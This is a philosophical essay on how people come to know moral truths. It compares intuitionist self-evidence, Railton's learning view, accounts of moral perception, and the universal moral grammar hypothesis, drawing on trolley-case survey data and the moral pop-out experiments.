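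A self-evident proposition need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her grandchild, which may sound false until one thinks of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo. Conversely, Sarah McGrath points out that the wrongness of encouraging children to smoke is obvious but not self-evident. Someone could understand the claim without being justified in believing it, for instance because she didn't know what smoking does to people. A better candidate for a self-evident moral truth, also from Audi, is that there is a moral reason not to burn a man with a red-hot poker, namely that it would cause him excruciating pain.

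It is not clear how understanding a claim could justify believing it, since people understand plenty of claims that they have no reason to believe. In the same paper, Stratton-Lake argues that intuition, not understanding, provides the justification. Michael Huemer holds a theory of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics* lists him among the intuitionists who no longer speak of self-evident moral propositions. On his view, an intuition is a state in which something seems true, much as a stick in water looks bent. He holds that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it until she finds reason to doubt it.

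Under Huemer's principle, even someone whom an evil demon is deceiving about everything has some justification for her beliefs, because things still seem to her to be a certain way. So the principle can explain why it is reasonable for people to start from their moral intuitions, but it can't show on its own that those intuitions give them knowledge.

Kappel (2002) identifies a different problem with Audi's definition. If people can understand a self-evident claim without believing it, and accept one without seeing that it is self-evident, then disagreement no longer refutes intuitionism. But it also becomes harder to show that more than a few moral claims, or even any, are self-evident.

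### The argument from necessity

The intuitionists' main argument against a purely experiential account concerns the principles that connect ordinary features with moral ones, such as the principle that suffering is bad. It goes roughly like this:

1. Basic moral principles are necessary: they could not have been false.
2. Experience shows what happens, not what must be so.
3. To draw a moral conclusion from what happens, a learner must already rely on a basic moral principle.
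4. So if people have moral knowledge, they know some basic principles without having learned them from experience.

The first premise is plausible. Suffering doesn't just happen to be bad, the way most swans happen to be white. It is hard to conceive of a world where agony feels exactly as it does here but isn't bad in any way. However, the learner's examples all come from the actual world.

To see the point of the third premise, suppose someone tries to confirm by observation that suffering is bad. She watches a dog with a broken leg and notes that it whimpers, limps and won't eat. To count the dog as evidence for the principle, she must first judge that its condition is bad, and she seems to need the principle to do that. She also can't say what observation would count against the principle. McGrath defends moral perception, but she remarks that people don't perform crucial experiments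 to find out what they ought to do, and that experience doesn't appear to serve as evidence for moral knowledge. Clarke-Doane (2014) quotes her in *Moral Epistemology* and adds that experience obviously helps people find out which acts have a given ordinary feature, but that they seem to use reflection to settle whether acts with that feature are wrong.

One weakness of the argument is that it infers from a truth's being necessary that it can be known without experience (a priori). According to *Rationalism and the Moral Benacerraf Problem*, early rationalists believed that all and only necessary truths were a priori. Few philosophers have accepted this since Saul Kripke's work in the 1970s. On his account, water is H₂O in every possible world, but chemists had to discover this. A naturalist can say that people likewise discover what badness consists in. The intuitionist can answer that chemists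 discovered only what water is made of, and that it takes reflection to see that nothing made of anything else would be water. If so, moral discovery would also need some a priori element, though perhaps a small one.

The third premise shows that a moral learner has to start from some moral assumption, but she could do so without knowing it to be true. Railton's priors are assumptions of this kind. The intuitionist's best reply is that someone who assumed that other people's suffering doesn't matter could predict events just as well as someone who assumed that it does. Unless reflection favours one assumption over the other, a learner who starts from the right one seems merely lucky.

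"Suffering is bad" may also be too easy an example. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton distinguishes pain as a sensation from suffering. Hot sauce activates the same circuits as pain, and people enjoy it, so painful sensations aren't always bad. Suffering is a safer candidate, but that may be because nobody would call a sensation suffering unless it mattered in a bad way to the person who had it. In that case the principle comes close to being true by definition, like "a vixen is female", and knowing it takes little insight. The principle that everyone's suffering matters equally is not true by definition, but some people who understand it deny it. Bedke notes that most of the principles intuitionists rely on are also not true by definition, and that it would be good to know what makes some of them knowable through understanding alone.

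### An ordinary capacity?

Mackie thought that awareness of objective values would require a faculty unlike any other. Intuitionists can reply that it requires only the understanding, which people use all the time. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that people recognise an obligation as immediately as they recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles. Ross compared his principles of duty to mathematical axioms and valid forms of inference. Mackie himself counted inference among the ordinary ways of knowing, but inference needs premises and rules, and people can't infer all of those from others.

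On this view, the capacity we use to grasp moral principles is not specific to morality. Railton and the intuitionists could then agree that moral knowledge requires no special faculty, but disagree about which general capacity provides it.

Other versions of intuitionism are less modest. John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that people can intellectually see the essences of kinds of act. On their view, people can see that protecting one's children from lethal danger is, by its essence, something there is strong moral reason to do. Seeing essences is less familiar than following an inference, and Mackie could fairly ask how it works. The modest version also depends on how well its comparison with mathematics holds up.

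### The comparison with mathematics

Moore compared ethical disagreement to errors in arithmetic, in a passage that Clarke-Doane (2024) quotes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*. If a man thinks 5 + 7 is 25, it is no surprise that he gets 34 when he adds 9. Moore suggested that people who disagree about ethics may also have made an early mistake, although it is far harder to persuade them of it.

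Clarke-Doane argues that having proofs doesn't set mathematics apart from morality, because a proof only shows that a theorem follows from certain axioms, and anyone could pick some moral principles as axioms and derive others from them. The comparison therefore depends on how people know the axioms, which aren't always self-evident. His example is the axiom of replacement in set theory. Roughly, if one replaces each member of a set with something else by a definable rule, the results also form a set. The axiom implies that there are extremely large infinite numbers, and it is plausible mainly because it lets mathematicians prove other things that they find evident. Accepting an axiom for this reason resembles how moral philosophers adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit.

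Mathematicians also disagree. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of the calculus, and Edward Nelson rejected even the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Few people take sides on such questions, but Clarke-Doane argues that self-evidence should be judged by the proportion who disagree among those with a view. He knows of nobody who denies that 1 + 1 = 2 or that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, apart from philosophers who think that all of mathematics or all of morality is mistaken. Neither claim is strong enough to support a whole theory. Moral disagreement often follows people's interests or religion, which may explain some of it away, but disagreement about axioms mostly does not.

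The philosopher Gilbert Harman drew a different contrast between mathematics and morality. Physicists need mathematics to explain their observations, so those observations indirectly support it, but nobody seems to need moral principles to explain an observation. Clarke-Doane largely accepts this, but points out that science needs only part of mathematics and can probably do without the axiom of replacement. He also finds moral explanations of historical events, such as those that appeal to the badness of slavery, much less convincing than mathematical explanations of physical events. This is more of a problem for Railton, who treats history as something like evidence about morality, than for intuitionists, who don't rest basic principles on observation.

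Mathematical knowledge raises a problem similar to Mackie's, because numbers don't cause anything and it is hard to see how people's beliefs about them could be reliable. Clarke-Doane thinks the problem may be less serious for morality, because moral claims are about people and acts, which do have effects. Wrongness itself may have no effects, but arguably neither does being a restaurant, and nobody is puzzled that people can recognise restaurants.

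But if we know who cooks, serves and pays at a place, we can tell from the concept of a restaurant whether it is one, whereas concepts alone settle very little about which acts are wrong. Clarke-Doane replies that even the existence of restaurants can be doubted, since some philosophers believe there are only particles in various arrangements. This reply seems too quick, because a philosopher who doesn't believe in restaurants still agrees with everyone else about where to get lunch, while someone who connects wrongness with different features will treat people differently.

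The comparison with mathematics also fails in a way that hurts the intuitionist. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, argues that mathematical realists can accept disagreement about axioms by being pluralists. For example, in Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a given point is parallel to a given line, while in other geometries there are none or many. All of these geometries are legitimate as pure mathematics, because each describes its own kind of space. Clarke-Doane now treats disputes about the axioms of set theory in the same way, but he denies that this works for practical questions. The bystander in Footbridge either pushes the man or doesn't, and it won't help him to hear that pushing is right in one moral system and wrong in another. Clarke-Doane also concludes that practical questions can require a single answer only because their answers don't depend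 on facts at all, which no intuitionist who believes in moral facts can accept.

Ross compared moral convictions with observations, calling the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people the data of ethics. But Ash and Clarke-Doane (2023), in *Intuition and Observation*, find that observation differs decisively from mathematical intuition in that scientists agree on the data their theories must systematise. The same difference threatens Ross's comparison, since thoughtful people disagree about cases such as Footbridge.

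### What Parfit and Railton agreed on

Derek Parfit believed in rational insight and thought that moral truths were not natural facts. In the interview, Railton recalls that he at first took Parfit to believe that non-natural features somehow explained the role of value in people's lives, and couldn't understand what that meant. Railton later learned that Parfit, too, thought the natural features of pain are enough to make it bad. Parfit insisted only that the concept of badness is not a natural one, and Railton agreed.

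Parfit pictured utilitarians and Kantians as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Railton suggested to him that naturalists and non-naturalists were doing the same, and Parfit agreed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volume III* describes how Parfit then looked for hidden agreement with Railton and others while defending his own version of non-naturalism, which he called "Non-Realist Cognitivism".

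Their agreement removes one reason to think people need a moral sense. If nothing has to be added to pain to make it bad, there is no extra ingredient to detect. But people still have to know that pain's natural features are enough to make it bad. Parfit and Singer think people can know this a priori, which Railton still disputes.

Railton's defense of his own account of value looks a lot like the reflection that intuitionists rely on. He lists conditions that anything must meet to count as value, such as guiding action and applying to the things that people ordinarily value, and checks that his account meets them. He says that this is no proof, but that his assumptions are not arbitrary as long as he would give them up if the concept turned out to be confused or to fit clear cases badly. Intuitionists are also willing to revise their views, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's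 *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a priori justification is fallible in any case. The remaining disagreement is about whether experience can give someone reason to revise a basic moral principle, or only her beliefs about what falls under it.

### Learned knowledge or insight

Railton thinks experience can deeply change moral views. When he was growing up, being found out as gay was socially fatal, and heterosexual people believed all sorts of things about gay people. In the 1990s many gay people came out, and others discovered that they had liked and admired gay friends and colleagues all along. Railton says people had been working from a bad dataset. He thinks an intuition draws on "a complex body of knowledge" that comes from such experience and isn't organised into simple principles.

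An intuitionist can accept that people stopped despising gay people after getting to know them, and say that experience corrected their beliefs about what gay people are like. On this view, the principle that a harmless difference doesn't justify contempt didn't need correcting. Similarly, two people who disagree about boiling lobsters alive may disagree only about whether lobsters feel pain. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that people held the principle all along, and many may have come to it only because they got to know the people they had despised.

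Ross thought that people come to see general principles through particular cases. Although this resembles learning, a case can help someone see a principle without being her evidence for it. A student may need a drawing to see why every triangle has three angles, but she doesn't need to measure more triangles afterwards. Likewise, nobody could think about promises without some experience of them, but this doesn't show that experience justifies the belief that promises matter.

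Railton's account is most convincing for quick verdicts about particular situations, where people often can't state a principle, and less convincing for abstract claims. For example, it seems clear that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Huemer trusts formal intuitions like this more than others because he thinks culture, emotion and self-interest distort them less. Sidgwick's claim that everyone's good is equally important doesn't look like a summary of experience either, since most people favour their own families. In the case of the child and her brother, the learning view lacked a reason for her to give his pain the same weight as hers, and Sidgwick's claim comes close to supplying one.

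Sidgwick's claim would supply that reason if it were self-evident. But Sidgwick thought an egoist, who aims only at his own good, could be rational, and never found a way to refute egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution explains the appeal of egoism but not that of impartiality. If they are right, the case for trusting this insight rests partly on a claim about human history, which nobody can know by reflection alone.

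## The case for moral perception

Intuitionists are most convincing about general principles, which people can take time to think over. But people also judge particular acts, often before they have had time to think. In Gilbert Harman's example, someone turns a corner, finds a group of youths setting fire to a cat, and doesn't need to work out that this is wrong. Defenders of moral perception hold that she perceives that it is wrong. They disagree about whether she does so through a separate moral sense, her ordinary eyesight, her emotions, or a sensitivity that comes from her upbringing.

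### Hutcheson's moral sense

The Earl of Shaftesbury introduced the idea of a moral sense, and Francis Hutcheson developed it in 1725. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014), Hutcheson thought people have many more senses than the familiar five. He defined a sense as any tendency of the mind to receive an idea from an object independently of the will. Someone who looks at a lawn gets the idea of green whether she wants it or not. Similarly, someone who watches a man help a stranger approves before she has considered whether she will benefit. On this view, the moral sense approves most strongly of a calm desire for other people's happiness.

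Hutcheson argued for a moral sense by elimination. He argued that self-interest can't explain approval, because we feel differently about a fertile field and a generous friend even when both are equally useful to us. He also rejected the view that moral claims are self-evident to reason. He considered the moral sense innate and pointed to the feelings of small children as evidence, but he didn't think that people are born with moral ideas. A child has to come across kindness before her moral sense can approve of it, just as she has to see something green to get the idea of green.

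Hutcheson's argument by elimination depends on his having considered every alternative, and Hume and Adam Smith proposed another, sympathy. Hume admitted that people sympathise more with friends than with strangers, but he thought they learn to correct for this, much as they allow for distance when they judge how big something is. Smith gave experience an even larger role. In Smith's account, people first want the approval of those around them, then discover that they can't please everybody, and so come to judge themselves as an impartial spectator would. If either account is right, Hutcheson described a real capacity but was wrong to think it basic.

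Hutcheson also had trouble explaining why the moral sense approves of kindness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that early moral sense theorists alluded to divine providence as an explanation. Without providence to guarantee that the moral sense approves of the right things, a creature born with a sense that approved of malice would be as confident in its judgments as we are in ours.

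### Values and colours

John McDowell compared values with colours in a 1985 essay. He thought Mackie had used the wrong model of perception by assuming that a perceptible value would have to be like a shape, which an object has regardless of how it strikes anyone. Colours are perceptible too, but they depend more on perceivers. On McDowell's account, to be red is to be disposed to look red to normal people in normal light, so no one can explain redness without mentioning how red things look. Yet a tomato is still red in the dark, and a person who calls it green is mistaken. Values might likewise depend on human responses such as admiration and indignation, and people could still be wrong about them.

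McDowell argued, however, that a red thing merely causes a certain experience, whereas a good or bad thing merits a certain response. He compared value to danger. A dangerous thing is one that it makes sense to fear, so spiders aren't dangerous just because they frighten many people. Similarly, a cruel act deserves indignation even if everyone present enjoys it.

This stops the view from implying that whatever people approve of is good, but it also makes the comparison with colour less useful. An optician can check whether someone's colour vision is normal by comparing her with other people. But to check whether someone's moral sensitivity is sound, we must already know which acts deserve indignation, which is what the sensitivity was supposed to reveal. McDowell accepted this circularity. He thought people can criticise any part of their moral outlook by relying on other parts, but can't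 check the whole from outside.

Sensitivity to moral reasons comes from upbringing. At a party, a kind person notices that one guest has nobody to talk to and sees this as a reason to go over. Someone less kind may notice the same guest and see no such reason. McDowell thinks that parents and teachers can train a child to see such reasons, though he doubts that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms what all kind acts have in common.

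### Seeing that an act is wrong

More recent writers, including Sarah McGrath, Robert Audi, Preston Werner and Robert Cowan, take moral perception more literally. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* gives the example of a woman who sees what looks to her like a cat on the mat, and is therefore justified in saying that there is one. If people can also see that an act is wrong, sight can justify moral beliefs in the same way. Philosophers would then need no separate theory of moral knowledge, and could answer moral sceptics with the replies they already give to sceptics about perception. The view also makes moral knowledge less intellectual, so a child who has never considered a moral principle could still have some.

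In *Moral Perception* (2013), Audi argues that people can perceive wrongness even though it has no colour or shape, because they perceive some features by perceiving others. An observer can see that a man is angry by seeing his flushed face and clenched jaw, although anger has no colour or shape either. She can likewise perceive a wrong by seeing the blow and the victim's pain, provided that she also feels that the blow is out of place. Audi doesn't claim that her experience contains a picture of wrongness. The blow and the pain cause her experience, so wrongness itself doesn't have to act on her eyes, which partly answers Mackie. Audi also defends self-evident moral principles, so a philosopher can accept both moral perception and insight into such principles.

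Even if Audi is right, much of what makes acts wrong can't be seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story about a French handyman who spent a whole day fitting a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. He asked for nothing, though the work would normally have cost more than six hundred euros. The neighbour and his wife ate lunch without offering him any. A few days later the neighbour suggested that they take a scuba course together for about 150 euros each. The handyman said he would love to but couldn't afford it, and the neighbour went alone. Most people who hear this think the neighbour behaved badly. But someone who watched the neighbour arrive at the course would see only a man who wanted to learn to dive. Perception is a more plausible source of knowledge about the burning cat, where most of what matters is visible.

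### The phenomenal-contrast argument

Defenders of moral perception, called perceptualists, need to show that people's experiences represent moral features. They borrow an argument from the philosopher Susanna Siegel. Suppose someone who can't tell pines from other trees takes a job cutting down all the pines in a wood. After some weeks she spots them at a glance, and they look different to her than they did on her first day. Siegel suggests that her experience now represents them as pines. The argument starts from a phenomenal contrast, a difference in what it is like to have two experiences, and infers a difference in what they represent.

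Werner (2016) applies this method to morality. He contrasts ordinary people with people who have severely reduced emotional empathy. With a man kicking a dog as the event, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two people watch the man kick the dog. One responds as most people do. The other lacks emotional empathy, though he knows that kicks hurt.
2. Watching the event is not the same experience for both of them.
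3. They see the same shapes, colours and movements, so these can't explain the difference.
4. The best explanation is that only the first person's experience represents the event as bad.
5. So perceptual experience can represent badness.

Werner considers and rejects four other explanations. He also assumes that there are moral facts and that people know some of them. The argument needs this assumption to support moral knowledge, because an experience can represent something that isn't there.

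The difference might instead lie in what each person notices. Toribio (2024) distinguishes the view that people perceive moral features from the view that moral sensitivity attunes their attention to what matters morally. On the attentional view, the first person notices the dog's flinch and the man's expression, while the second sees the scene without noticing either. Their experiences would then differ even though neither person saw any badness. Such attention would still be valuable, since people can't respond to suffering they overlook, but the observer would need a further step to get from noticing the flinch to judging that the kick is wrong.

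Emotion provides an even simpler explanation. The difference between Werner's two people is that the second lacks emotional empathy. The first person's distress is part of what it is like for her to watch. If her distress accounts for the whole contrast, there is no need to suppose that she also sees badness. Some perceptualists welcome this explanation because they think the emotion is itself a perception.

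### Emotions as perceptions of value

In *Feeling values*, Hammond (2019) argues that certain emotional experiences are perceptions of value. When pressed to explain why causing pain for its own sake is wrong, Hammond's students almost always say that it feels wrong. They hardly ever say this kind of thing about two plus two equalling four. Hammond takes their answer literally. On this view, people become aware of an act's badness through indignation, which is not a side effect of a thought that already seems true. Their stated verdict comes later and rests on that awareness.

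Moral perception would explain what a person without empathy is missing. He may know from reliable people that kicking dogs is bad, but he seems to lack an understanding that others have. *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* considers the proposal that accurate perceptual experience gives people an insight into what things are like that even quick and reliable testimony can't. The proposal is about perception in general, but it fits his case.

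However, we expect people to have reasons for their emotions, but not for what they see. If someone says that she sees a dog, it would be odd to ask for her reasons. If she says that she is angry with her brother, it is natural to ask why, and she will answer that he read her diary. Her anger is justified only if he did read it and reading it was an offence, so it seems to need support from elsewhere before it can support the belief that he wronged her. Emotions can also be irrational. If she is still terrified of a spider that she knows to be harmless, her fear is unreasonable, whereas she is not unreasonable if a straight stick still looks bent in water after she learns that it is straight.

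Hammond also needs to explain which feelings reveal moral features in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to theories that trace moral judgments to quick feelings of liking and disliking, since people don't regard everything they dislike, or even everything that angers them, as morally wrong. A chess player may be furious at losing to a fair opponent. To treat that anger as misleading and her anger about the diary as informative, she has to use some understanding of what counts as a wrong.

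### Inference and background belief

In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), Pekka Väyrynen explains moral experience without moral perception. He argues that the standard examples are transitions in thought. The observer perceives only non-moral features, such as flames and a struggling cat. Her moral beliefs, training and habits then lead her to think that this is wrong and to have the feelings that usually go with that thought. With enough practice, she makes the transition so fast that she doesn't notice it. The experience of immediacy is therefore compatible with either account, and Väyrynen's has the advantage of using only capacities that everyone already accepts.

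David Faraci's objection in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception* (2015) applies even if people do have perceptual experiences of wrongness. A driver who glances at her fuel gauge can see that the tank is nearly empty without consciously inferring it, but she gets this knowledge from the needle only because she already knows how its position relates to the fuel level. Faraci argues that whenever people perceive one thing by perceiving another, the perception yields knowledge only if it draws on background knowledge of how the two are related. On Audi's account, people perceive wrongness by perceiving things like blows and pain. They would therefore already have to know how blows and pain relate to wrongness, and moral perception can't be the source of all that knowledge.

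If Faraci is right, we may still get a lot of everyday moral knowledge from perception, just as we learn a lot about fuel levels from gauges. But perception would not explain how we get basic moral knowledge, so the problem the intuitionists faced would remain.

### Faces and chess positions

Perceptualists reply that Faraci's principle demands too much. A woman recognises her friend Tom in a crowd by seeing features such as the shape of his nose and the set of his eyes. She couldn't describe these features well enough for a stranger to find him, and she doesn't seem to know any principle like "whoever has this nose and these eyes is Tom". Past meetings have trained her vision so that she now simply sees that it is Tom. Werner disputes the claim that moral perception needs prior moral knowledge, and those on his side of the debate hold that experience can train a perceptual capacity without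 first giving the person beliefs to reason from.

Expert chess players provide a second comparison. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, a master can rebuild most of it from memory, while a beginner can place only a handful of pieces. Most of the master's advantage disappears when the pieces are arranged at random, so it doesn't come from a better general memory. Years of play have taught the master to see patterns, and she may notice that a king is weak before she has calculated any moves.

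The two comparisons make it believable that people learn to recognise wrongs at a glance, but they do less to explain how the learning starts. The woman could connect the face with Tom because someone introduced him, and if she greets the wrong man he will tell her so. The chess player knew from the rules what winning was, and lost games when she misjudged positions. A child learning to recognise wrongs needs a similar starting point and similar correction. Adults' verdicts could provide both, but then the adults must have got their own knowledge from somewhere.

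Cowan argues that moral perception may be possible because other mental states, such as emotions, affect what people experience. But this kind of influence can also make an experience worthless as evidence. In Siegel's example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. She would be foolish to treat his face as confirmation. Likewise, if an act looks wrong to someone only because she already believed, without good reason, that such acts are wrong, the experience gives her no further reason to believe that they are.

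### The moral pop-out effect

Psychologists have tested whether morality affects what people see. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked participants whether each string was a word. Some words related to morality, such as "kill", "should" and "just", and others did not, such as "die", "could" and "even". On average, the two sets of words were equally long and equally common. Participants identified the moral words correctly more often, by about four percentage points, when the strings appeared for around 40 to 60 milliseconds. At that speed people can only just make out words, whereas they see almost nothing with less time and nearly everything with more.

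Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, attributed the effect to semantic priming. Reading "doctor" activates related words in memory, which makes "nurse" easier to recognise a moment later. The moral words in the experiment were related to one another ("crime", "guilty", "jail") and could have primed each other, while the other words had little in common ("steel", "house", "exchange"). If so, any set of related words should show the same advantage. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words for clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", and found an advantage of 8.6 percent, against 3.9 percent for moral words and 4.3 percent for words about transport. Because words with no moral content also showed the effect, it is not on its own evidence of a special moral sense.

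Gantman and Van Bavel responded with two new experiments in *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* (2016). They reasoned that if moral words pop out because people care about justice, the effect should shrink once justice has been done. In the first experiment, 79 students looked at a poster of eleven wanted men before the word task. Some saw a version that marked two of the men as arrested, and others saw one that marked eight. Overall, the students identified 63 percent of moral words and 58 percent of the others. The gap was 8 points when most of the men were still at large (61 against 53 percent) and 3 points when most had been caught (65 against 62).

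In the second experiment, 85 students read a news story about a homeless man who died defending a woman from a mugger. The story had two versions that differed only in the last line, where the police either had or had not caught the killer. When words were shown for 40 to 60 milliseconds, the gap between moral and other words was 10 points if the killer was free and 5 points if he was in prison.

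Since both groups had read almost the same text, Gantman and Van Bavel argue that priming can't explain why the gaps differed. They also report that in the first experiment, among students who saw most of the men at large, the effect was present from the first trial, before any moral word could have primed another. And they object that Firestone and Scholl compared separate experiments without randomly assigning participants to them. Firestone and Scholl reply with further figures from their own data, which show that when participants had just seen a moral word, their recognition of later moral words improved by 5 percent more than their recognition of other words, as priming predicts.

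The new results are suggestive but fragile. In both experiments, the influence of justice on the effect was at the edge of statistical significance. In the first, the researchers analysed 39 participants before deciding to recruit 40 more, which makes a chance finding more likely. The test of the first trial was exploratory and found no effect among students who had seen most of the men caught. An unsolved murder might also keep crime on a reader's mind, which would make words about crime easier to retrieve from memory. Gantman and Van Bavel acknowledge that their method can't fully separate seeing a word from having it readily available in memory.

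Other methods have not settled the matter. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, recorded an early electrical response in the brain that marks automatic detection of a change. Only immoral stimuli produced it, whether or not they were relevant to the task. This is evidence of fast processing, but the brain might have responded to an ordinary feature that often accompanies immorality, such as threat. *Morality extracted under crowding impairs face identification* describes it as unsettled whether morality alters what people initially perceive.

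Even a clear result in Gantman and Van Bavel's favour would give perceptualists only limited support. Recognising the word "kill" is very different from seeing that a killing is wrong, and a person could be quick to spot moral words and still have terrible moral views. The two psychologists also attribute the effect to a general process by which people's goals affect what they notice, rather than to a special moral mechanism, and they point out that hungry people are better at detecting words for food.

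### Perception and the learning view

Hutcheson's moral sense conflicts with the learning view because it is inborn and its distinctive function is to approve and disapprove. A child with only general abilities would lack it. Hammond's position is harder to classify because it relies on emotions, which serve many purposes besides morality, and Railton also thinks that people learn about value through feeling. But Hammond holds, as Railton does not, that values are features of a unique kind, to which feelings give access, and that reflection on emotional experience reveals some moral principles a priori.

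The learning view is compatible with the idea that people come to see wrongs after years of experience. Railton thinks that learned models shape perception as well as feeling and action, so he can agree with McDowell that a good upbringing changes what a person sees. A child who at first hears only a loud noise when she hits her brother may later hear that he is hurt, and later still that she has wronged him.

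But what she learns to perceive will depend on her teachers. Someone raised among the prejudices Railton remembers from his youth might have seen two men holding hands and found it shameful, without any sense of inferring it. To her, this would have felt just like seeing that burning a cat is wrong. She could discover her mistake by getting to know gay people, but not by looking harder at the two men.

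## The case for an innate moral faculty

People from many countries give similar answers about moral cases that nobody taught them, such as Switch and Footbridge. If upbringing alone decided what people see as wrong, their judgments should vary about as much as their upbringings. The legal scholar John Mikhail, the philosopher Susan Dwyer and the psychologist Marc Hauser explain the similarity by supposing that people are born with a moral grammar, an unconscious system of concepts and rules that sorts acts into permissible, obligatory and forbidden. They model it on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with the basic principles of language.

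The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes universal moral grammar as perhaps the most influential theory to combine innate and cultural factors. On this theory, children everywhere start from the same principles and learn the details from their societies, much as children with the same capacity for language grow up speaking Japanese or Spanish. All societies restrict killing, for instance, but they disagree about whom the restriction protects. Moral disagreement therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a defender can attribute any agreement to the grammar and any disagreement to culture.

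### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued that children know more about their language than their evidence could have taught them. English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears only short sentences like this could conclude that one always moves the first "is". She would then turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake children hardly ever make. Chomsky inferred that children are born expecting grammatical rules to depend on the structure of a sentence and not just the order of its words.

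The moral version of this poverty-of-the-stimulus argument goes roughly like this:

1. By a certain age, children follow moral rules that draw some subtle distinction.
2. The examples they have met by then also fit other rules, which ignore the distinction.
3. A learner with only general abilities would often settle on one of those other rules.
4. Children rarely do.
5. So children are born with something that steers them to the right rule.

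In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), Mikhail defends the first step against the philosopher Chandra Sripada. Mikhail thinks Sripada pictures children as learning simple commands like "share your toys", which adults could easily teach them. He argues that even young children know much more. By age three or four, they use an agent's purpose to tell apart two acts that had the same result. Adults, most of whom have never studied law, also have views about self-defence, duress, provocation and negligence that resemble legal rules.

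Such a list suggests that "share your toys" is a poor model of moral knowledge. But the argument also depends on what evidence children get, and nobody has a full record of what a child sees and hears about right and wrong in her first four years. Whatever steers children may also not be specifically moral, since expecting people's purposes to matter also helps a child predict what they will do next. These gaps in the argument don't show that the learning view is correct, however. Margolis and Laurence argue in *In Defense of Nativism* that neither side should be presumed right.

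The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby looked for a specialised mechanism in how adults reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people make many mistakes when they check for violations of an abstract rule linking numbers and colours, but fewer when the rule forbids people below a certain age to drink alcohol. Cosmides and Tooby took such results to suggest that moral judgment evolved as a separate capacity. But adults have had far more practice with rules about drinking than with rules linking numbers and colours, so the difference could also come from experience.

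### How a moral grammar would analyse an act

Mikhail has worked out in detail what a moral grammar would do. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he argues that before people can judge an act, they have to turn what they see or hear into a structural description of it, which sets out its causes, effects and purposes. For Footbridge, this takes four steps:

- Put the events in order. The bystander pushes the man, the man falls onto the track, the trolley hits him, the trolley stops, and the five live.
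- Work out which events cause which.
- Mark the effects as good or bad. The man's death is bad, and the survival of the five is good.
- Infer what the bystander intends. Without evidence to the contrary, the grammar presumes that he is aiming at the good effect. Everything on the causal path from his movement to that effect is a means, and everything off the path is a side effect.

In Footbridge, the trolley stops because it hits the man, so hitting him is on the path and counts as a means. In Switch, the path runs from turning the trolley to the safety of the five. The trolley also hits the man on the side track, but the five would be just as safe if he weren't there, so hitting him is a side effect.

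Mikhail then applies rules he borrows from law and moral philosophy. One prohibits intentional battery, which is harmful or unwanted contact with someone's body. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad effect if the good effect outweighs it, there is no better option, and the bad effect is neither the agent's end nor a means to it. Diverting the trolley passes this test, but pushing the man in Footbridge fails it because the collision is the means of stopping the trolley. His death is not the means, since his body would stop the trolley even if he survived.

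Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues tested the distinction in an internet survey of about 5,000 people, published in 2007. About 85 percent thought it permissible to divert the trolley in Switch, and about 12 percent thought it permissible to push the man in Footbridge. In two more closely matched cases, the bystander could turn the trolley onto a side track that looped back towards the five. In the first, only the body of a man on the loop would stop the trolley. In the second, a heavy object behind the man would stop it, so hitting him was a side effect. About 56 percent thought it permissible to turn the trolley in the first case, and about 72 percent in the second.

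These figures suggest that people distinguish means from side effects, since the bystander's movements are the same in both loop cases. But the loop cases differ by 16 points, while Switch and Footbridge differ by 73. Most of the larger difference must have another source, perhaps an emotional reaction to using force on someone. Mikhail can reply that pushing a person is itself a battery, so the bystander in Footbridge commits one more battery than the bystander in the loop case where the victim is used as a means.

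Only about a third of the people who judged Switch and Footbridge differently could give an adequate reason. Hauser and Mikhail take this as a sign that the principles behind these judgments are unconscious, as they are in grammar. However, Railton uses the same comparison with native speakers to support his view that people learn their intuitions. English speakers also have many unconscious habits peculiar to English, which they can't have been born with. A learning theorist could even accept Mikhail's structural descriptions as accurate about how adults judge, because they don't show how adults came to judge that way.

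### Moral and conventional rules

Research on children should be more informative about origins. The psychologist Elliot Turiel asked children about breaking moral rules, such as by hitting another child, and conventional rules, such as by wearing pyjamas to school. Children as young as six say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it, but they are much more willing to accept pyjamas at a school that allows them.

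In a 1981 study, Judith Smetana found signs of the distinction in even younger children. She interviewed 44 nursery-school children, the youngest about two and a half, using pictures of familiar offences. They rated moral offences, such as hitting, as more serious than conventional ones, and were more likely to think them wrong even without a rule. This is evidence that independence of authority, one of Railton's marks of a moral point of view, appears early.

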